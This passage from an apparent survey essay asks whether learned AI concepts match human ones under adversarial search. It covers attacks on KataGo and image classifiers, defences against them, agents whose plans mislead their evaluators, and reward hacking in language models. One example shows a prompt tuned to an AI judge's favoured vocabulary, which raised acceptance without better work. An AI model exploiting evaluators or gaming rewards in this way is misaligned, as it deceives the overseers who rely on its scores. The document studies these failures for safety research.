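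From December 2022, KataGo's developers had it play a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. In each case below, the attacker had trained against the defence and won by capturing a ring.

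| Defence | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks require more computing. A new attacker that used less than 5% of the nine-round defender's computing won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. An attacker could make it give away two stones for no benefit, and this attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

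The successful ring attacks differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People see these as minor variations, none much harder to defend against than the others. The defended networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on but not the next variation. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo fails to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn, even after many examples in which that feature decides the game.

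This is the clearest case in which a highly capable system lacks a human concept. KataGo's judgement makes it lose games that it was trained to win, so Buckner's suggestion that a network may have found a better category than ours doesn't apply. The vision transformer also loses, which is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks fail because they process mainly small areas of the board. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such rings on purpose.

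People had a large advantage in this comparison because the attackers practised against an unchanging copy of KataGo and could check its reply to any position. Nobody can do that to a human champion, who would also start to look out for rings after the first loss. Human players may have weaknesses that only a similar search would reveal, but the ring isn't one of them, because a novice can learn to defend against it from a short explanation.

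## Which inductive biases have been built in, and what they achieved

Practising on many ring-shaped groups did not give KataGo the concept it lacked. Instead of only giving a system more examples, other researchers have tried to build in a bias towards learning certain concepts. For the third premise to hold, such a bias must make the system rely on the features people use, even when other features predict the answers equally well. It must also keep the system relying on those features for inputs unlike the training data, including inputs found by search. A classifier that recognises photographs of cats by their outlines meets the first condition but fails the second if it also labels static as a cat.

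### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has the longest record of these attempts. The training program alters each picture to fool the network, then trains the network on the altered picture with the original label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

min E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the minimum is over the network's weights θ, and the maximum is over every change δ in an allowed set S. As before, L is the loss, x an image, y its correct label, and E the average over the data. The inner part looks for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part looks for weights that keep the loss low in spite of it. If S contained only "no change", this would be ordinary training.

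The program approximates the inner part by taking several small steps with the fast gradient sign method. If a colour value changes by more than the limit, the program moves it back to the limit. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255.

This search isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't do much better. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attack. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

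The earlier example of a visible shape and a faint pixel pattern shows why adversarial training should favour human features. The pattern predicted the label better on ordinary images but was almost useless under attack, so adversarial training favours the shape.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial training as a way for engineers to impose a prior on what a network learns. The engineers choose a set of input changes that people don't notice, and training pushes the network to ignore those changes too. The paper compares this to engineers' use of convolutional layers to make networks ignore an object's position.

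To test the idea, they took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the first until a network represented it in nearly the same way as the second. With a standard network, the adjusted picture often still looked like the first photograph, but with an adversarially trained network, it came to resemble the second. When they limited how far the first photograph could change, the adversarially trained network's representation stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than the changes used in training. The method also worked on pictures of things outside the training classes. So training against tiny changes had affected how the network represented very different images.

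These results depend on the search, however, as Nanda and colleagues found when they changed theirs.

### The best robust accuracy and the human ceiling

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above 46%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by training a large network on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic pictures. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a way to improve a trained network by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their averages. Applied to the same type of network, this method produced the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), with 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on ordinary images. All the robust accuracy figures allow changes of up to 8/255.

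Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far the approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures each, and fitted the resulting losses to a formula. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E (here a constant and not an average) remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Better training methods could lower this cost, but simply scaling up the 2024 methods is impractical.

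The limit is below 100% partly because some attacks change what the picture shows. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and on average got about 64% right. If people also correctly labelled the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong object as the network.

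Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human figures are rough because they come from three people who knew the project. The pictures were also designed to fool a network, and an attacker who could target a particular person might lower the human score. Even so, the gap is about 17 points with or without the invalid pictures, and it comes from pictures that people could still recognise.

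Adversarial training also makes networks worse at classifying ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with standard ones. Where he could find a standard model with exactly the same architecture, the robust version was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. The theory of non-robust features predicts some loss, because a network that stops using faint but useful patterns loses the accuracy they provided. This loss may be acceptable for a system that has to use "person" in the ordinary sense.

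But only part of the loss comes from ignoring what people ignore. *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, 2023) reports that adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unusual images, such as ones with distorted frequencies. People cope well with many such images, so a network with human concepts shouldn't get worse at them.

### Where robust networks put their boundaries

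Robust accuracy measures agreement with people only on images close to natural photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on images less like photographs. It searched for pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, where one might see a lion and the other a race car.

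The researchers searched over the inputs of an image generator trained on photographs instead of adjusting pixels directly, so that the pictures would contain object-like shapes rather than static. At each step, the search program tried 22 variations and moved towards those that both networks classified most confidently in the intended ways. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels without a time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

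| Who predicted a person's choice | Share predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A network that the picture was designed to split from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the same four networks, on pictures designed for other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 other robust networks | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other people who saw the picture | about 85–87% |

The average for the targeted networks in the first row had to be 50%, so it is weaker evidence against them than it looks. One network in each pair chose the first label and the other chose the second, so every human answer agreed with exactly one of them. A single network could still have matched people's answers nearly every time while its rivals were wrong. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored at least 85.5%. In the real experiment, none of the four stood out, even on pictures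 where all ten people agreed.

The 17 other networks give a fairer comparison, because the search had not targeted them or the people. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 agreed with people more often, though with so few networks they could easily have missed a weak relationship.

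Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network's behavior only within a small distance of each training image. Beyond that distance, nothing in the training objective directly determines where the boundaries between categories should be. Engstrom and colleagues' experiments show that the bias extends beyond the small image changes used in training, and Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs shifted people's and robust networks' classifications in the same direction. But the bias doesn't extend far enough to give networks the same category boundaries as people.

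One alternative is to train a network to model what pictures of each class look like, not just how to tell the classes apart. Reznik and colleagues cite evidence that text-to-image models, when used as classifiers, have a human-like shape bias and make errors similar to people's. Freiesleben also expected image-generating models to have richer concepts. No one has tested whether these models' class boundaries match people's on pictures like these.

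### Looking at several resolutions at once

People usually recognise an object from several slightly different views. Their eyes make small, rapid movements, and the object looks blurred unless they look straight at it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to build both effects into a classifier without adversarial training.

Their program shrinks each CIFAR picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the copies again, and stacks them with the full 32-pixel version. It also adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. The network classifies the whole stack, so an attacker needs a change that works at several resolutions.

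The method also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, predictions based on its earlier layers often still favour "dog". So they attached a small classifier to many of the layers and combined their predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

Suppose nine layers score "dog" at 2 and "car" at 0, while an attacker makes a tenth layer score "dog" at 0 and "car" at 30. Averaging gives 1.8 for "dog" and 3 for "car", so the one manipulated layer decides the outcome. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. The nine layers now have 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", and the tenth has −30 for "dog" and 0 for "car". It then subtracts each label's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here. Finally, it takes the median score for each label, or another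 middle-ranking score, so "dog" wins by 0 to −2.

The most striking result was that when an attacker started from a blank image and changed it to raise the classifier's probability of "cat", the image developed recognisable cat features instead of looking like static. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose attack images usually make sense to people will also be robust. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, or 78% and 51% with some adversarial training.

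Other researchers soon disputed these figures, reporting in their first rebuttal that an attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to nearly zero. But the attack, which ran for up to 20 rounds, mistakenly allowed each round to change the picture by 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the total change could reach 160/255, which is plainly visible.

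The critics acknowledged the error and worked with a second group to repeat the evaluation. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) report the corrected results in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Each attack in this table stays within 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
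| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, designed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The standard attacks had failed because the classifier's randomness and the CrossMax rule made its gradients misleading. This is called gradient masking, and it makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Zhang and colleagues used existing techniques to design their changes on a copy of the classifier that simply averaged the layers' scores, then applied those changes to the real one.

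Zhang and colleagues tested 100 pictures per dataset and used the public code, which didn't include the larger or adversarially trained versions. Fort's preliminary figure for a stronger version on CIFAR-100 was above 20%. He also found that some successful attacks misled people. At a lecture, most of the audience labelled an altered picture of a house as a road when given only a few labels to choose from. A small share of the remaining failures may therefore be invalid pictures like those Bartoldson and colleagues found. However, many of the changes Zhang and colleagues made had no visible meaning.

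About 11% is better than the 0% of the standard classifier described earlier, so looking at several resolutions probably helps a little. But it's far below the 75% that adversarial training has reached, and it shows that readable attack images are not a reliable sign of robustness. Kulveit's example of a network with more human-like concepts was a classifier trained on several resolutions. Its concept of a cat may be more human-like, but only for the images that an ordinary search finds, since a better search still finds images that it misclassifies.

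### Training on human similarity judgements

A more direct approach is to teach a network which things people consider similar. Muttenthaler and his co-authors had already shown that stretching and rotating a network's representations could bring them closer to human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used this technique to retrain whole networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

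The main obstacle is that large networks need many examples, and human judgements are expensive to collect. The researchers dealt with this in three steps.

1. They took a large vision model and adjusted its representations to match people's answers to the odd-one-out task, including how uncertain people were. This "teacher" picked the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time on new examples, close to the maximum of about 67%.
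2. They had the teacher group ImageNet photographs into clusters of related things. Using these clusters, they put together sets of three photographs, and the teacher gave a probability for each possible answer. This produced as many artificial judgements as they needed.
3. They trained other vision models, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

For each set of three photographs, the student's loss is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers and qᵢ are the student's. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a student that gives each answer a probability of one third has a loss of about 0.46, and one that matches the teacher has a loss of zero. Because the student is trained on these probabilities rather than on a single right answer, it also learns when the answer is unclear.

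The researchers collected new human judgements to see what had changed. Some sets mixed very different things, others required fine distinctions within a category, and the rest tested the boundaries between categories.

| Kind of judgement | Students before | Students after | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
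| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on comparisons between very different things. One of the original models, for example, represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of shared colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it represented lizards as more similar to other animals. The student models could agree with people more often than people agree with each other because the researchers compared the models' answers with the most common human answer, which is easier to match than any one person's.

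The students also improved at other tasks. When they learned new categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose for every model when the test pictures showed different varieties of the training categories. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that often fool classifiers, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Muttenthaler and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for the value of human-like similarities than Sucholutsky and Griffiths' comparison of existing models, because they changed the similarities within a model and measured the effect. The result supports the first condition, that a bias should make networks use the distinctions people use, and shows that the benefit carries over to some unfamiliar photographs.

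The result is much weaker evidence about inputs found by search, because photographs that happen to fool classifiers are easier to handle than images an attacker has designed for a particular network. The student models also learned from a program's imitation of people, so they may have picked up its mistakes. The method also needs people to judge what is similar, which is easy for lizards and fruit, but people disagree much more about fairness or harm.

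Training on language doesn't seem to make this retraining unnecessary. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the same sets of photographs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that handles pictures and text. It did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, or slightly better, but worse than the retrained models.

### Seeing as an infant does

Babies' vision is blurry at first, with low contrast and little colour, and it improves over months and years. This may push them to learn overall shapes before fine detail. In 2025 Zejin Lu, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues trained networks on pictures that became clearer in roughly the same way. They reported that these networks relied on shape more than any previous model and resisted noise, blur and adversarial attacks better than conventionally trained networks.

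The order of training is an attractive bias because it needs no extra human labels and no attacks during training. There is good evidence that it changes which features a network uses, but the evidence on adversarial attacks is harder to judge, because multi-resolution ensembling also looked robust until somebody designed an attack specifically for it. A preference for coarse features isn't enough to make a network robust. In experiments that filtered fine detail out of the training pictures, networks came to rely on coarse features but were no more robust. Chen and colleagues also found that a network can classify by outline while its individual units still detect colours and textures.

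### Agents that can use only named concepts

All of these methods encourage a network to learn human concepts but leave it free to learn others. A stricter method makes a system choose its actions using only concepts that people have named. In 2024 Quentin Delfosse and colleagues built game-playing agents of this kind, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents).

A SCoBot makes decisions in stages. It first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as the position of a ball. It then calculates relations between the objects, such as the distance from the ball to the player's paddle. Finally, it chooses an action from these quantities alone, using rules that people can read.

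The researchers used SCoBots to find an unexpected fault in agents that play Pong, a simple video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agents scored very well, but they began to lose when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, even though a person needs to watch only the ball. The agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. The opponent in this version is a simple program that moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is nearly as informative as the ball's.

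This would have been hard to notice in an ordinary network, because its scores were excellent and its internal activity is difficult to read. The SCoBot's rules, however, referred to the opponent's position by name. After the researchers removed the opponent from the concepts the agent could use and retrained it, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

Giving the agent human concepts did not make it use the right one, since "opponent" and "ball" are both human concepts. It failed much as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin, because two things had always appeared together in training. But the human concepts made the mistake easy to find and fix. This supports a modest version of the first premise, that human concepts help people correct an agent but do not guarantee that it behaves well.

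The method works in Pong because the screen contains three objects and people can list everything that matters. Designers of a household robot or a general assistant can't do this, and the agent can't take into account anything they leave out. The first stage also has to identify the objects correctly. If a neural network does this job, it may have adversarial examples too, and readable rules about a "person" are of little help when the network misidentifies people.

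### Whether more human-like models are more robust

Each of these biases makes a system more like people in some respect. If human-likeness were a single quality, improving it in one respect would tend to improve it in others, and engineers could choose whichever bias was easiest to build in. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested part of this idea in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* by comparing 144 image models on 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks measure how well a model predicts activity in the brain's visual areas, while others measure how closely its answers and errors match people's or how well it copes with distorted pictures. The researchers then attacked every model with AutoAttack at three strengths.

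They averaged each model's scores within each group of benchmarks and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy these averages explained.

| Average score for | Change of 0.25/255 | Change of 0.5/255 | Change of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain activity | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on distorted and other pictures | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

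How closely a model's behaviour matches people's is almost no help in predicting its robustness to adversarial changes, even ones far smaller than the usual 8/255 or 4/255. Hoak and colleagues chose small changes because larger ones would have reduced many models' accuracy to nearly zero, making it impossible to compare their robustness.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest perturbation size, the best predictors included how similarly a model and the brain respond to natural textures, and how often the model classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. On other benchmarks, models that matched people better were less robust. However, testing 105 benchmarks at three perturbation sizes gives 315 correlations, and about 16 would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if no benchmark were related to robustness.

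When the researchers plotted the models so that those with similar benchmark scores were close together, the robust ones formed a tight cluster, while the others were spread widely. They conclude that robustness is associated with a specific combination of human-like properties, and that engineers could train for these properties directly. But some of the models had undergone adversarial training, which may be a simpler explanation for both their robustness and their similar scores. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to train a model for the human-like properties without adversarial training and then attack it.

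Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven models whose first layers imitate the brain's primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. They suspect that gradient masking had made these models look more robust in earlier studies than they were.

No single human-like bias tested so far is enough. Training on similarity judgements improved how networks organise broad categories, and adversarial training improved their resistance to small changes, but neither gain guarantees the other. Combining the two might do better, but the weak correlations give no reason to expect that it would also remove the remaining differences from people. Engineers would have to test for each difference separately, using attacks designed for the particular system.

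## Whether a learned concept survives optimisation

Suppose engineers found a bias that made a system's concepts match ours on nearly everything people had tested. The fourth premise also requires the match to hold when an agent optimises for those concepts. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand is rarely wrong. An agent, however, uses its concepts to compare plans and picks the one that scores highest, and a plan may score highest because the agent has scored it wrongly.

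### A measure that is right 99.9% of the time

A hypothetical agent chooses among randomly generated plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent can't see these values, so it relies on a learned measure. The measure is exactly right for 99.9% of plans. For the other 0.1%, the score is unrelated to the plan's value and comes from a wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3.

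About 1,000 in a million plans have these errors. The best correctly measured plan scores about 4.9, but roughly 50 mismeasured plans score higher, and the highest scores about 9.7. The agent therefore picks a mismeasured plan almost every time. Since that plan's score is unrelated to its value, it is worth 0 on average, the same as a plan picked at random.

| Plans the agent compares | Chance that it picks an error | Average true value of its choice | Average with a perfect measure |
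|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 | 4.9 |

A test on random plans would give the measure an accuracy of 99.9% in every row. Searching more plans improves the agent's choices up to about a thousand, and makes them worse after that.

This depends heavily on how large the errors are. If the wrong scores came from the same bell curve as the right ones, every plan would be equally likely to score highest. With 0.1% of plans scored wrongly, the agent would then pick an error only 0.1% of the time, even among a million plans. Designers therefore need to know how large the worst overestimates are, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. In image classifiers, they are large enough that a network can confidently label static "cat".

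In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general and more alarming result. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system's pursuit of a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The toy agent similarly does best at around a thousand plans, but its mistakes are much milder because they are average plans rather than terrible ones.

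The amount of search a learned measure must withstand also depends on what it is used for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers a main AI system that works alongside a helper model. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper's mistakes if training rewards it for raising the helper's score, or if it understands its own situation. The risk is lower if the helper only inspects the main system for hidden goals, because the main system's training then depends little on the helper's output.

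### The disagreement over "squiggles"

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about whether training could ever remove such errors. Christiano was working on a plan in which people and AI assistants together train slightly more capable assistants, over and over. Yudkowsky commented on a summary of this plan, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes the exchange.

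Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns. He meant inputs that look typical of the training data but that the network handles in a way nobody intended, as with adversarial examples. He accepted that gradient descent could reach human-level ability, but thought no physically available amount of computing power would remove the squiggles by itself. He would have given Ian Goodfellow, one of the inventors of the fast gradient sign method, a billion dollars to try to develop a squiggle-free method, but doubted that Goodfellow would have a competitive one by the time anyone was trying to build general AI with machine learning.

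Christiano replied that classifying every small alteration of a natural image correctly probably requires a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano didn't claim to have solved the problem, and Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018) lists worst-case guarantees, including robustness to adversarial inputs, as a major open problem in the plan. But the plan didn't require a perfect copy of human values. According to the FAQ, getting many details of our values wrong matters little if the assistant avoids major catastrophes, which people can usually recognise. Similarly, it would matter little if the toy agent picked a mediocre plan by mistake, provided it never picked a disastrous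 one.

In 2024 Zack Davis, who wrote *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, judged that the evidence leaned towards Christiano's view, though he said he was not an expert and that it might be too early to tell. Part of his evidence came from an adversarially trained digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues. An attack had to change a digit a great deal before the classifier's accuracy collapsed, and by then many of the changes made sense to people. For example, the attack erased part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 7 or a 4, though some of the changes were still meaningless specks. Davis put more weight on Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes designed to fool robust networks also change what people see.

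Evidence up to 2026 supports part of each prediction. Robust accuracy has kept rising with larger networks and more data, as Christiano expected. But scaling 2024 methods to match people would be impractically expensive, and robust networks still do worse than standard ones on ordinary pictures, so they aren't fully competitive. Yudkowsky's forecast about timing has held so far, since companies are already trying to build general AI and nobody has a squiggle-free classifier.

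Davis's optimism looks reasonable for small changes to photographs. It is harder to defend for searches over a wider range of images, because the images that even the most robust networks assign to a class form a set with many more dimensions than the set of photographs in that class.

A commenter under the essay pointed out that adversarial training is difficult to set up for an agent's values. The method needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each altered input. With photographs, engineers assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. This assumption fails for plans, because changing one step can turn a good plan into a terrible one. Engineers could ask people to judge each plan, but this would be slow, and a search might find plans that fool the people too.

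Another commenter doubted that robust classifiers are possible for many categories people care about. For example, whether a business plan will make money may depend on tiny details in ways too intricate for any learned boundary to follow. The reply was that some function from plans to profits does exist, and that the worry is that our tools can be accurate on every normal plan and still be wrong about an artificial one. On either view, someone who searches for a plan the classifier gets wrong is likely to find one.

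### Typical faces and maximal faces

Image generators suggest a more hopeful view. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, because if designers left out a single component, such as boredom, a powerful agent might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet networks trained on photographs learn to include noses. Almost none of the portraits on a website of generated faces had anything obviously wrong with them, though she once saw one made of neon green goo.

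Grace argues that an adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Learning from many examples should instead produce small inaccuracies, and she couldn't think of a set of values very close to human ones that would be a disaster. People's values also differ, so if an AI's values fell within the human range, a future shaped by them might be no worse than one shaped by another person's.

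Nate Soares of MIRI was not persuaded, and said he would take notice only when the image that a system rates as most face-like looks human. A face generator draws typical faces, whereas an agent that uses learned values to choose plans searches for the plan that scores highest by those values. In the debate that followed, one participant set a generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable setting, and got a normal face. But this was the generator's most typical face, and Soares had asked about the image that a system would score as most face-like.

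Grace and Soares can both be right. In terms of the toy case, Grace's portraits are like plans drawn at random, nearly all of which the agent measures correctly, while Soares was asking about the highest-scoring plan out of a million. The searches that Salvatore and colleagues ran on standard animal classifiers produced static, so a similar search on an ordinary face detector would probably not produce a face.

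Grace's defenders replied that nobody has to run that search. Image generators can combine a general model of what pictures look like, which keeps the result realistic, with a classifier that steers it towards the user's request. A planner could work the same way, drawing plausible plans and favouring the good ones. The objection is that such a planner is safe because it stays close to what is typical. If an image generator had learned from every kind of picture except faces, a classifier would struggle to steer it to a convincing face. A plan for something nobody has ever done may likewise resemble nothing in the training data. Such a planner would suit ordinary tasks but lack some of the benefits that make people want very capable agents.

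### Acting on a value without chasing a score

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to picturing an agent as something that searches for the highest-scoring option. In his post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), he imagines two ways a mother might change a son who misbehaves at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. A son with the first goal gains whenever he fools her, but a son with the second doesn't, because he isn't trying to impress her.

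Turner argues that designers build something like the first boy when they train an agent to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. An agent meant to make diamonds should care about diamonds. If it instead cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects a plan to produce, it has a reason to look for plans that mislead the evaluator, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. He thinks even a panel of enhanced humans with 5,000 years to assess each plan wouldn't be safe, because some plan would manipulate them into giving it a huge score.

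The second boy still plans, but he doesn't search through every possible plan. Turner said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of his planning happens in the habits of thought that suggest them. An agent that understood its own fallibility would also see that searching all possible plans would turn up some that it would wrongly judge to be good. Since it wants diamonds, it would avoid that kind of search.

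This would help the toy agent only partly. If it compared three random plans, it would pick an error about once in 800 tries, but its choices would be worth just 0.85 on average. To do better, it would need a source of good candidates. If training shaped that source by rewarding plans that scored well, some of the dangerous search would already have happened during training.

One commenter expected that, in a fair economic contest, an AI that searches for the best-scoring plan would beat one that doesn't. Turner expected the opposite, because an agent that searches everything has to waste effort defending its judgement against its own search. Another commenter pointed out that planning is useful, so people will probably build systems that plan, and somebody will have to make them safe. Turner answered that he didn't object to planning itself, and that he had no proposal for getting the benefits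 of search without the risks. He also said that a child with bad values would still be deadly.

People mostly act on their values without searching for whatever excites them most, as Turner says, yet they regularly fall for scams, cults and destructive ideologies. Turner attributed most of these cases to other people who design ideas to win converts. His critic replied that many such ideas come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking as one, and so might come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner said he now thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but didn't think this affected his original point about evaluators.

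The most important objection for the fourth premise was a short question about how the mother gets her son to care about working hard. Whatever method she uses, he will have his own concept of hard work, and it may differ from hers. He won't look for the difference, which is an advantage over the first boy. But he may still find it by accident, and he would see nothing wrong. A commenter on Davis's essay made a similar point about AI, that a programmer can see an exploited loophole where the agent sees a brilliant, unconventional solution.

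*Take 5*, a post about natural abstractions, argues that limited search has another drawback. A "lazy" learner, which stops at the first workable solution, may avoid strange and adversarial extremes, but it will also miss many concepts that most agents would find useful, possibly including human ones. The post suggests making systems less lazy in a controlled way, or using information about people to direct what the systems learn.

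### What happens when a model optimises a learned reward

AI companies already optimise language models against learned measures, so researchers can directly observe some of what optimisation does to a learned concept. Typically, a company trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The classic measurements come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They needed a true score to compare with, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose in proportion to √K and then fell. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far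 the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. When a system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, researchers usually put K at

log N − (N − 1)/N,

using natural logarithms. This gives 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

More optimisation doesn't always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of systems that select among several answers. Depending on the conditions, more selection can bring steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. Wahi's simplest example is a measure that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are always wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly,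 so choosing the top one does no harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that optimisation systematically pushes models towards flaws the evaluator can't detect. Wahi's view is easier to defend, because the outcome depends on where a measure's errors lie and whether the search can reach them.

A small search can be enough if an error is close by. In one working product, an automatic change to a model's prompt raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt simply used vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's job was to find defects, and its precision at that did not improve.

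Collecting more human judgements is the obvious remedy, and Aouad and colleagues worked out how much it helps. In their theory, the true reward of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the original model can then be at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

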